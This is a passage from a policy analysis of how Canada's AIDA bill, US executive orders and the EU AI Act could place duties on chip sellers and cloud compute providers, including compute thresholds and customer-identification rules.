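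Section 9 required whoever first made a machine learning model available for use in a high-impact system to take measures on the model's training data and biased output, and to prepare a model card, a standard description of the model. Section 10 required whoever first made the finished system available to assess foreseeable harm, test its safeguards, include features for human oversight and write an operating manual. Section 11 required whoever managed the system's operations to keep people overseeing it and collect feedback from users. If the system caused serious harm, the manager had to stop operating it and report to the AI and Data Commissioner, who would enforce the Act.

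Sections 7 to 8.2 set out similar duties for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, and added an assessment by a qualified third party before release. A new schedule listed seven classes of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing. The new definition of an AI system no longer mentioned human activities, so it would have covered the protein model.

The two versions of the bill would have treated the two suppliers as follows.

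| Provision | Who has the duty | Company that only rents out chips | Company that only sells chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, regulated activity (a) | Anyone who processes data on human activities for an AI system | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| 2022, regulated activity (b) | Anyone who designs, develops or offers a system, or manages its operations | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| 2023, sections 7 and 8 | Anyone who makes a general-purpose system available | Not covered | Not covered |
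| 2023, section 8.2 | Anyone who manages a general-purpose system's operations | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| 2023, section 9 | Anyone who makes a model available for a high-impact system | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2023, section 10 | Anyone who makes a high-impact system available | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2023, section 11 | Anyone who manages a high-impact system's operations | Probably not covered | Not covered |

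The amendments removed the data-processing paragraph, the part of the 2022 text most likely to cover a cloud provider. They left "manages the operations" undefined, but the attached duties favor a narrow reading. For example, a company that only rents out chips can't easily collect feedback from the users of an application it has no access to.

Most large cloud companies do more than rent out chips. A company that also offers another developer's general-purpose system, as Amazon does with Cohere's, would have been making that system available, though not for the first time. Section 8 would have required it to pass on or publish the developer's plain-language description. The heavier duties in section 7, including the third-party assessment, would have applied to whoever first made the system available. A cloud company could therefore have had full duties for its own models, lighter ones for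 Cohere's, and none for the GPUs it rented to Cohere.

The timing of AIDA's duties mattered at least as much as the roles they applied to. Under section 5.1, the regulatory part of the Act applied only to systems and models made available in the course of trade, and to the management of systems used in trade. ISED said that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, and presented this as alignment with the European Union's AI Act. A developer could therefore have rented the 10,000 GPUs in Quebec for a hundred days with no duties to the Commissioner during training. It would have needed records of how it had built the system if it later released it as a general-purpose system, but would never have had any duties if it kept the model to itself and never used it in business.

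Supplier duties would have been hard to add even if everyone had supported them, because they are most useful during training, which the amended bill did not regulate.

Under section 10 of the amendments, if a high-impact system included a model whose maker had not taken the steps in section 9, the company offering the system had to make sure they were taken. A drafter might adapt this technique for compute by requiring developers to rent only from providers that keep certain records. This would require few resources from regulators and would affect foreign providers too. It would not catch a developer who was hiding from regulators, because the developer would be responsible for checking.

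### Inspections and orders to stop

The Commissioner could audit a company if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to. The amended section 15 let an inspector conducting the audit enter "any place other than a dwelling-house", use the computers there and copy their data. This power was not limited to the audited company's premises, so an inspector investigating a developer could apparently have entered the data centre where its system ran. But only the audited company had to assist or could be ordered to supply information. The data centre operator would have had to let the inspector in but would have had no duty to keep useful records.

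Section 16 of the bill also allowed the minister, after an audit, to order a company to stop offering or operating a system if there was no way to bring it into compliance. Under section 17, the minister could issue such an order without an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the use of a high-impact or general-purpose system created a risk of "imminent and serious harm". The minister could then file the order in the Federal Court, where it would have the force of a court order.

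The minister could have issued section 17 orders only to a company that made the system available or managed its operations. Under section 17, the minister could have ordered Amazon to remove a model from its catalogue, but could not have ordered a data centre in Quebec to disconnect a foreign developer that had ignored an order. AIGS Canada considered the power to stop operations essential, and probably much more effective than fines. If a developer had no staff or assets in Canada, the effect of that power would have depended on whether anyone else within Canada's reach had to obey.

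### AIGS Canada's first brief

AIGS Canada made its hardware proposal on 3 November 2023, before the minister's full text was available. Its 22-page submission was the most comprehensive the committee had yet received on AIDA, according to AIGS Canada's *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations*. The proposal on suppliers was one entry in a long table in that submission.

AIGS Canada (2023) recommended requiring infrastructure providers and the designers and owners of AI hardware to know their customers and report their capacity. It also recommended giving the regulator an explicit power to license all three groups, and allowing regulations to adjust the requirements as circumstances changed.

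AIGS Canada argued that compute is a bottleneck for large training runs and that a malicious group training a dangerous system might move fast. To have time to stop it, the government would need to know beforehand what hardware and infrastructure existed in Canada. AIGS Canada added that information about the supply chain for high-risk systems would help the government track the capacity to build more dangerous systems.

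The proposal was part of a larger plan to rewrite the bill around four levels of risk. The top level, "unacceptable risk", included any system trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which AIGS Canada took to mean roughly anything larger than GPT-4. Under the plan, nobody could possess such a system until a new commission found it safe beyond reasonable doubt. The next level, high-risk general-purpose systems, started at 10²⁴ FLOP and included the supplier duties.

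These thresholds were low. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, about 290 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, and about 2,900 would reach 10²⁵. At $30,000 a chip, 290 would cost just under $9 million, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford. AIGS Canada also wanted regulators to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, and accepted that the 10²⁵ clause would lose its purpose once an ordinary personal computer could train an unacceptable system.

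The proposal set no separate minimum size for suppliers, which is a more serious drafting problem. Read literally, it could treat a student with a gaming computer as an "owner" of AI hardware. AIGS Canada also didn't say what a supplier would have to do to get a licence, or what would happen to a chip designer in California that never applied for one. It described its proposed licence for developers as a simple online application, and may have had something similar in mind for suppliers. It also wanted criminal charges for people who unlawfully pursued or enabled the development of high-risk general-purpose systems. That wording could have included a cloud provider, although its examples were people who distribute source code or model weights.

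The commission proposed by AIGS Canada would have had at least 50 staff and governed high-risk and unacceptable systems "and their hardware". AIGS Canada modelled it on the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses uranium mines and fuel plants as well as reactors. That model helps explain why the plan covered hardware, although GPUs have far more uses than uranium.

The case for knowing Canada's computing capacity is fairly good on its own. Counting large clusters would cost far less than licensing, and the government would know where to look in an emergency. The count would not show who was using the clusters, so finding a malicious group would have depended mostly on the customer checks.

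### The second brief and the schedule

The minister's amendments contained nothing on hardware. ISED's guide, which describes stakeholder feedback under five headings, does not mention hardware suppliers or infrastructure providers.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AIGS Canada, testified on 29 January 2024 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*). On 1 March, the organisation sent the committee a second brief, *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024). On the need to include hardware providers, it referred the committee to the first brief, not the testimony.

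By then the bill was at a late stage, and AIGS Canada cut its long list to five changes it thought would be simple to make. The fourth was to add a schedule to the Act listing the kinds of company with duties, with hardware as the example. Regulators could update the list, and each kind of company could have its own rules. The idea came from the minister's schedule of high-impact uses, which AIGS Canada called "a very elegant solution" and wanted to copy for the value chain.

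AIGS Canada offered two versions. Its preferred version moved all three of the minister's roles from the text to the schedule. The fallback left them in the text and used the schedule only to add new roles. The group also gave the committee a full copy of the bill with the suggested wording highlighted.

AIGS Canada asked for considerably less in its 2024 brief than it had in 2023. It had originally wanted the statute itself to provide for customer checks, capacity reports and licences, but now it asked for a way to add suppliers later.

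#### The case for a schedule

The main attraction is speed, because if a new kind of company becomes important, such as a broker that resells computing time from dozens of small data centres, cabinet can add it without waiting for Parliament. AIGS Canada argued in 2023 that the American government's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be out of date by the time AIDA took effect.

A schedule also allows different rules for each kind of business. It could require a chip seller to record its sales and a cloud provider to identify large customers, without requiring either to write an operating manual for a system it didn't make.

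The method has precedents. ISED defended its schedule of uses by pointing to the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act. A closer precedent was in the privacy part of Bill C-27 itself, which had a schedule of organisations with one entry, the World Anti-Doping Agency, and a second column setting out which of the agency's personal information the law covered.

#### The case against

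In these examples, Parliament had already decided what the duties were. Under the minister's amendments, cabinet could add insurance pricing to the list of high-impact uses, and the duties in sections 9 to 11 would apply. Those sections make no sense for cloud providers, so if cabinet added "cloud providers" to a list of companies, the Act would not specify their duties, and cabinet would be choosing those as well.

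Critics already thought AIDA left too much to the government. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau, in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, objected that the bill lacked substance and relied on undefined terms. A schedule of companies would have made that problem worse. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* traces other weaknesses to the bill's origins in a federal economic development department. AIGS Canada likewise warned that ISED's task of promoting innovation conflicted with regulating the industry.

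AIGS Canada also thought that cabinet was too slow and too political to make the important regulations, and asked for the Commissioner to have that power, with oversight from Parliament. Its proposed schedule of companies depended on this change. Without it, cabinet would presumably have made the decision about hardware, since the minister's wording gave cabinet control of the schedule of uses.

Businesses would also have had reason to complain. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and a company choosing between Quebec and Ohio would not have known whether Canada would add it to the list before the building opened. Under the preferred version, a future government could also have removed developers from the Act without a vote in Parliament, because a cabinet that can add to a list by regulation can usually delete from it too. The fallback version is better because it avoids this problem.

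#### What a schedule would have needed

Adding a schedule alone would not have been enough, because section 5.1 confined the regulatory part of the Act to systems and models on the market or in use. Parliament would also have had to extend that part to the supply of compute. AIGS Canada did want section 5.1 changed, but its reason was that weapons risks and loss of control can arise during research.

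Under the bill, the Commissioner could audit breaches of the regulations and the government could attach administrative penalties to them, but the offence carrying the $10 million fine covered only sections 6 to 12. A supplier whose duties existed only in regulations could not have been prosecuted for that offence unless one of those sections, or a new one, required it to comply with the regulations.

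A drafter could answer much of the objection about cabinet's power by listing the permitted kinds of duty in the Act, such as keeping records, identifying customers and reporting capacity. Cabinet would then decide which duties applied to which suppliers, and above what size. The amendments already limited cabinet's discretion to change the schedule of uses by requiring it to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be, who would suffer it, and whether another law already adequately addressed it. Similar tests for suppliers, along with a minimum notice period, would have helped data centre companies plan.

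Cloud providers and chip sellers were already well known in 2024. If members of the committee thought these companies should have duties, they could have written them into the Act and left only the thresholds to regulation. A schedule makes more sense for companies that don't exist yet. For hardware, it appealed partly because it would have let the committee avoid deciding whether suppliers should have duties.

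### What the industry wanted

Most of the argument over the value chain was about how to divide duties between developers and deployers. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services supported that division in her February 2024 testimony. It would not have covered chip rental by Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the planned amendments a step forward. In its *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) Amendment Feedback* (2024), the Chamber asked for closer alignment with international definitions. That request counts indirectly against a hardware category, since the EU's Act has none and Canada would have been alone in imposing a duty on hardware suppliers.

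Hardware companies were also represented in the process through the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2023), which has computer hardware companies among its members and submitted its brief on the day the minister's text went to the committee. Little can be inferred from how suppliers reacted to AIGS Canada's idea, because it took up only one table entry in 2023 and two short passages in 2024, and the government had shown no interest in it. A company with limited time to lobby would reasonably have spent it on the sections that were already in the bill.

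### Two other proposals to widen the bill

Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto scholar of AI regulation, spoke at the same hearing as Tessari L'Allié and also wanted the government to know more about who was building large models. The first recommendation in her written brief, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (Hadfield, 2023), was a registry of large AI models. Developers would be responsible for registering, but a regulator could compare the registry with suppliers' lists of customers who had rented thousands of chips and ask about any who had not registered.

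Alexandre Shee was concerned about a different group of suppliers, the people who collect and label training data. He told the committee on 7 December 2023 that companies were cutting costs at these workers' expense. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, he cited a *Wired* article about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did this work for as little as one cent a task. IAPP's *Canadian Parliament's Bill C-27 hearing delves deeper into AIDA* reports that Shee supported passing the bill but considered it incomplete without this part of the supply chain.

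Shee wanted disclosure duties modelled on Bill S-211, the Canadian law requiring larger companies to report what they do about forced and child labour in their supply chains. A compute version would require developers, as the buyers, to disclose which cloud companies they used and how much computing power they rented. It would be cheap and would cover foreign suppliers, but it would again miss developers who conceal their work.

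The government could have partly implemented both proposals without another amendment. Sections 7 and 9 already required measures on training data, in accordance with regulations, and those regulations might have required companies to disclose how they obtained the data. Section 7 also required developers of general-purpose systems to take "all measures prescribed by regulation" before release. AIGS Canada thought this clause was broad enough to allow licensing. If so, it was probably broad enough to allow a registry of released models. Hardware suppliers were harder to include because the Act gave them no role to which regulations could add duties.

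### The end of the bill

IAPP reported after the December hearing that stakeholders already doubted the bill would pass before the next election. The bill was still in committee in January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all bills that had not passed. The House never adopted the minister's amendments, which included the three roles, the schedule of uses and the wider powers to stop systems.

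Champagne launched a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 as a stopgap, and it remained in place after the bill died. The AI Governance Tracker lists 51 signatories by March 2025, including Cohere, and describes the code's commitments as addressed to developers and deployers. Even the voluntary rules therefore had no role for a company that supplied only chips. Lawyers interviewed for Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* do not expect a new version of AIDA soon.

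## Deciding which companies are covered

AIGS Canada's first proposal set no minimum size for suppliers, so it could have covered a student with a gaming computer. A drafter can narrow such a duty by a company's role, the listed chips it sells, the size of its facility, or how much compute a customer uses. Each of these tests covers some companies that raise no concern and misses some that matter.

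### Describing what the company does

The simplest definition describes a business, for example "a person who rents computing power to others", but it is hard to tell what counts as renting. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, uses a common classification of cloud services. Infrastructure services give customers processors and storage, on which they install their own operating system. Platform services give them tools for building and running their own applications, and application services give them finished software, such as a word processor.

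A law limited to infrastructure services would be easy to avoid, because a provider could add a few tools and call its product a platform. Heim and colleagues instead count a company as a compute provider if its customers can decide what to run on the hardware. This definition includes some platforms but excludes companies that only offer ready-made models. It also excludes game-streaming services, which may own thousands of GPUs but let customers run only the games in their catalogues.

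If a law defines a compute provider by its role, as anyone who supplies computing power to others, it covers a university that shares a GPU cluster with a nearby hospital and a web host with a dozen GPUs. It does not cover a company that trains models on its own chips and supplies nobody else. Adding the words "including itself" would cover that company, as Heim and colleagues want, but also every firm with a server room. A definition based on role therefore needs a minimum size as well.

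A law that covers whoever "operates a data centre" would cover Core Scientific but perhaps not its tenant CoreWeave, which knows the customers. A duty to identify customers is therefore better placed on whoever "owns or controls AI chips", and a duty to keep intruders out on whoever operates the building.

### Counting the chips a company sells

The natural measure for hardware suppliers is their sales of chips on a list. A list that names products, such as the H100, is clear but goes out of date with the next product launch. A list that describes chips by performance also covers future products, but manufacturers can design chips that fall just below the limit. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia did this by producing a version of its leading chip with slower connections. The government tightened the formula a year later, which also restricted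 sales to China of the RTX 4090, a video game graphics card.

A duty on sellers that used a similar formula could therefore apply to an electronics chain that sells gaming cards, and to purchases by game studios and university laboratories. A minimum sales volume would exempt most shops. It should be measured in total performance rather than number of chips, because some chips are much faster than others. Nvidia lists its 2026 Rubin GPU at about four times the speed of an H100 for 16-bit calculations and nearly nine times for 8-bit ones. A company that sold 9,000 Rubin GPUs would fall outside a rule that started at 10,000 chips, even though it had supplied several times as much compute as a company that sold 10,000 H100s.

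A test based on sales misses chips that their makers don't sell, such as the TPUs Google installs in its own data centres. The wording "sells, leases or puts into service" would cover them. No wording about sales will cover chips that customers bought before the law took effect.

### Measuring the facility

Bills in the US Congress have mostly measured data centres by their electricity supply. The Congressional Research Service lists bills with thresholds of 20, 50 and 100 megawatts. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so these thresholds correspond to roughly 8,000, 20,000 and 40,000 of its newest chips. A regulator can check electricity supply without asking what the machines are doing, though how easily depends on each bill's wording. The 20- and 50-megawatt bills use the site's maximum rated capacity or its total peak load. The 100-megawatt bill, the RECLAIM Act,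 uses the peak demand in the electricity contract. A contract is easier to inspect, but a company could perhaps stay under the threshold by signing two smaller ones.

Power thresholds also cover sites with ordinary servers that host websites, stream films or process bank payments. Some bills add a condition about the share of computing used for AI, but then someone has to find out what the machines are doing, and the main advantage of measuring power is that nobody has to. As chips become more efficient, a site can also do more computing each year while staying below the threshold.

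#### The American cluster definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, measured computing capacity directly. According to *EO 14110* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the Secretary of Commerce had to make any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the Secretary wrote a different definition, the duty applied to a set of machines that

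- were in a single data centre;
- were connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second; and
- could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that data could pass from one to another, even if only through machines in between. The order applied regardless of the owner's business, so a university or a weather service with a big enough cluster would have had the same duty as Amazon.

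The order gave no way to work out how many chips it takes to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. It can process 8-bit or 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but the shorter numbers are less precise. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the government had not said which precision it meant.

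Manufacturers' advertising adds another complication. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to a footnote in the chip's datasheet (Nvidia, 2024), such figures assume *sparsity* and are half as high without it. Sparsity lets the chip skip calculations when some of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, but developers seldom use it to train large models.

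The table divides 10²⁰ by the speed of one chip, for both the H100 (the leading chip when Biden signed the order) and the Rubin GPU.

| How the operations are counted | H100s needed | Rubin GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | No published figure |
| 4-bit, for training | Not supported | 2,900 |
| 4-bit, for running models, with sparsity | Not supported | 2,000 |

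So the same legal text could mean 101,000 chips or 2,000. The low end would cover many more organisations than the drafters intended, since 2,900 Rubin GPUs fit in about 40 Nvidia cabinets.

Counting a chip's fastest operations can greatly overstate the computing power a weather service can use. Forecasting programs have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, and a Rubin GPU performs only 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about a thousandth of its 4-bit training speed. A forecaster with 5,000 of these chips would run its programs at no more than 1.65 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but a regulator who counted 4-bit operations would put the cluster at 1.75 × 10²⁰. The words "for training AI" might have exempted the forecaster if they described the cluster's purpose, but not if they only described the kind of operation to count.

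American export rules have a neater solution. They multiply a chip's speed without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value, and use the highest result. An H100 scores about 15,800 using either its 16-bit or its 8-bit speed. A Rubin GPU scores 140,000, nearly nine times as much. By this measure, a cluster equal to 101,000 H100s would need about 11,400 Rubin GPUs, and choosing a different row of the table would not change the count.

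#### The 2024 revision and the repeal

In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that cleared up some of this. The rule excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry does. It also raised the link speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. But it still named no number format, so the number of Rubin GPUs needed to reach the computing threshold would have ranged from 2,900 to 25,000, depending on the format used.

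Owners would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It expected all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey, or about two and a half full-time jobs, so the reporting itself would have taken little staff time for companies of that size.

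Industry had objected more to the vagueness than the cost. In *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*, Lang (2023) told a House subcommittee on behalf of ITI that the order did not explain who in the Commerce Department would collect the information, why, or how the department would protect it. The proposed rule specified that the bureau would collect the information to assess whether industry could support national defence, and would treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act. The rule never became final. President Trump (2025) revoked Biden's order in *Executive Order 14148* on 20 January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had used a similar definition.

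### Counting what a customer uses

Training a model depends on how long a developer runs a cluster as well as how fast the cluster is, so a law can set its threshold at the total number of operations a customer performs. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, which partly addresses the objection that a dangerous biological model may need little compute.

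The two American thresholds fit together. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second performs 4 × 10¹⁹, so it reaches 10²⁶ in

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The cluster definition covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster a tenth of that size could still have trained one, but it would have taken about ten months.

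A threshold on use covers customers who run ordinary workloads for a long time. About 800 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a threshold of 10²⁵ a year would include a university consortium that shares 800 chips among hundreds of researchers. It would also include a company that trains no models and only uses somebody else's model to answer customers' questions. Counting only training would exclude that company, but the provider would then have to distinguish training from inference.

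The distinction between training and inference is becoming harder to draw. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. The model produces many answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the computing goes into producing answers, which looks much like inference from outside. The bureau's proposed rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", so these operations would have counted as training, but a provider with only billing records and network traffic could easily have left them out.

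#### The same job divided among four providers

Suppose a developer wants to do that month's work without attracting attention. It rents 25,000 H100s from each of four unrelated providers that own no other chips. Each provider's cluster can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second, a quarter of the threshold in Biden's order. Even if a regulator counted 8-bit operations with sparsity, the most inclusive measure for an H100, each cluster would reach only 9.9 × 10¹⁹, which is still below the threshold. After 29 days, each provider has supplied about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, giving the developer 10²⁶ in total, but no provider has a cluster large enough to report or a customer who used 10²⁶ operations on it.

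Splitting the job across several sites slows it down, because the links between sites are slower than those inside a building. If the job lost a fifth of its speed, it would take about five weeks instead of four. A developer that wanted to hide what it was doing might well accept that delay.

The order would still have required the developer to report the training run, since the threshold for developers counted the whole run. Dividing the run avoids only the rules for suppliers, which are meant to catch developers who don't report.

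The order also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but this requirement was even easier to avoid. Until the department wrote its own test, a model counted only if it both needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster that met the single-site definition. Even if the four providers had compared records and found they were serving the same foreign customer, the model would not have counted, because no single cluster that met the definition would have trained it.

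The bureau's decision to drop the single-site wording would have helped if one company owned all four buildings and connected them with a fast enough network. It makes no difference here because each of the four owners possesses only a quarter of the machines.

A lower threshold for each customer works better. If providers had to report any customer who used more than 10²⁵ operations in a year, all four would report this developer, and a regulator could add the figures together. To avoid being reported, the developer would have to use about eleven providers or false names. The drawback is that the university consortium with 800 chips would also be close to the threshold. The law should also count a customer's subsidiaries together with the customer, since the developer could otherwise split the job among four subsidiaries as effectively as among four providers.

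### How the EU's AI Act treats suppliers

The European Union has the most detailed AI statute in force. The statute puts no general duty on companies that rent out compute, but it affects them indirectly in two ways.

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, and any company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act's preamble mentions services for training and testing models, so a cloud company that supplied computing for a hiring tool could plausibly need such an agreement.

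Even so, the agreement would be of little use to regulators. It exists to help the provider comply, so the cloud company would not have to report anything to an authority or check anyone's identity. A developer who ignored the Act would not ask for an agreement. Article 25 also has no effect on a developer who trains a general-purpose model that nobody has yet built into a high-risk system. The article's technique resembles the one in section 10 of Canada's amendments.

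The Act also affects suppliers through its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue against the classification. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, its test results and how many businesses use it.

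The 10,000-chip training job worked out earlier would pass the 10²⁵ threshold after 29 days and end at three and a half times that figure. The developer would have to test the model, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its machines can meet the last duty only with the data centre's cooperation, so it has to write security terms into the contract. The data centre would then have a contractual duty to the developer but no duty to the Commission.

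The Commission proposed a revision of the Act in November 2025, which Parliament and the member states negotiated in 2026. The revision does not change this arrangement. It mainly changes timing, moving the start of the high-risk duties, including Article 25, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

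Another proposal, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, sounds more like a law on suppliers. It responds to the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud companies. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Warso write that its cloud provisions would create four levels of assurance for public procurement and would probably preserve the status quo. A test of a cloud company's independence from foreign governments is a poor model for safety duties, because that independence has little to do with whether the company knows its customers. The proposal is also far from becoming law. heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reported on 24 November that the Parliament's lead negotiators had only just produced their draft position, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026)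 notes that the Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing.

### The case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the risks it is meant to catch.

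Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking much larger ones. She cites Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B a year later. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data and then by six. This gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon, which was trained on 3.5 trillion fragments, and about 7 × 10²³ for the small Llama, which was trained on 15 trillion. The better model therefore took about a fifth of the compute. That gap is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest, but a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would still catch only Falcon.

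Hooker also pointed out that the training figure leaves out improvements that developers make afterwards, such as letting a model use tools. This objection has grown stronger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and developers now use a lot of compute to let models reason at length before they answer. Lang, for ITI, had more broadly doubted in 2023 that compute was "necessarily an indicator of risk".

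In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure and propose using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine its developer's obligations. Compute suits the first step because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check it. Article 51 uses compute in roughly this way, since the developer can contest the presumption.

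Hooker's argument is persuasive against rules that use a compute threshold alone to decide what a developer must do. It has less force against a threshold for suppliers. A law that requires companies with large clusters to register covers them because of their computing capacity, which is the same whether customers use the chips to train models or to run them. The shift towards inference is a reason to prefer measures of total capacity or total use to measures of training alone. But regulators can't tell from registration which customers are dangerous.

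Hooker did not reject thresholds altogether. She suggested that governments adjust them as models change and combine compute with other indicators of risk.

### Fixed, adjustable or combined

A number fixed in the statute gives companies certainty, which matters when they plan buildings that take years to finish, but it quickly becomes outdated. In 2024, the bureau thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. By May 2026, the world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, enough for about 200 clusters each performing 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

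An adjustable number avoids this, but the legislature has to say which way it should move. If a statute only tells the government to keep the number "up to date", companies cannot predict whether they will be covered in three years. The bureau expected to update its thresholds in a way that might limit how many more companies had to report, which implies raising them as clusters grew. AIGS Canada wanted to lower its thresholds as algorithms improved. The number should rise as the largest training runs grow if the law is meant to monitor the developers with the newest abilities, but it should fall if the law is meant to keep track of anyone who could build a model of a given ability.

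The EU has a reasonable procedure for changing its threshold. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure on its own, but the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. A Canadian statute could likewise state the threshold's purpose, set an initial figure, and require notice before the government changes it. This would give cabinet far less discretion than the schedule of companies that AIGS Canada proposed for AIDA.

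Combining tests narrows a law if a company has to meet all of them, and widens it if meeting any one is enough. Biden's rule on foreign customers required both a large training run and a large single-site cluster, so it didn't cover a large run divided among smaller clusters. If either condition had been enough, the rule would have covered that run because of its total size, provided someone added up the parts. Cybersecurity laws often combine a company's sector with its staff numbers or revenue, but revenue is a weak guide for AI infrastructure because a new company can borrow enough to fill a data centre before it has any customers.

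For a duty to register and identify customers, a workable definition might read:

> "compute supplier" means a person who owns or controls AI chips in Canada and allows anyone, including itself or an affiliate, to run software of the user's choice on them, if the chips that the person and its affiliates own or control in Canada have a total processing performance above 150 million.

"Total processing performance" is the measure used in the export rules, and a separate clause would have to define it. A threshold of 150 million is equivalent to about 9,500 H100s or 1,070 Rubin GPUs, and that many Rubin GPUs fit in fifteen cabinets. The threshold would cover the 10,000-chip data centre in Quebec and, if they were in Canada, each of the four providers in the divided job. It would not cover the student, the web host or the consortium with 800 chips. It also would not cover Core Scientific wherever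 the tenant controls the machines, so a duty about physical security would need its own definition, probably based on electrical power.

A large weather service might still be covered, because it runs software of its own choice on its own chips. Exempting it by name would be simple, but an exemption for "scientific research" would invite developers to describe their training runs as research. A safer rule would require every large owner of chips to file a short annual return, and apply the more demanding duties only to those that rent out chips or train models above a second threshold. The weather service would then spend an afternoon a year on the return, and the regulator would know where its 5,000 chips were if someone else began using them.

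## Requiring cloud providers to identify customers and report large uses

AIGS Canada asked in 2023 that infrastructure providers know their customers, but it did not set out what a provider would have to do. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a detailed plan for cloud companies, adapted from the checks that banks make to stop money laundering. A provider would identify any customer whose use of compute came near a set threshold, find out who owned the customer, ask what the compute was for, keep records, and report some customers to the government. They suggested starting the threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so it would have applied to very few customers at the time.

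American lawmakers and officials have since tried several versions of this *customer identification duty*, also called a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. Neither Congress nor California has enacted one, but an American export rule of November 2026 applies part of the idea to data centres abroad.

### Identifying the customer and its owners

An ordinary customer can open a cloud account with little more than an email address and a credit card. Companies told the US government in 2021 that they collected no standard set of information beyond these, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Many providers also hold phone numbers, tax numbers and IP addresses, which indicate where a customer connects from, but Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can fake much of this information.

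Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers ask each large customer for proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors. Providers would also ask for the name, birth date, nationality and home address of each *beneficial owner*, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. They would then check the answers against government registries. A genuine company can answer quickly because its bank has already asked the same questions. Providers usually have time to ask, since an order for thousands of linked chips normally goes through a sales team well before the work starts.

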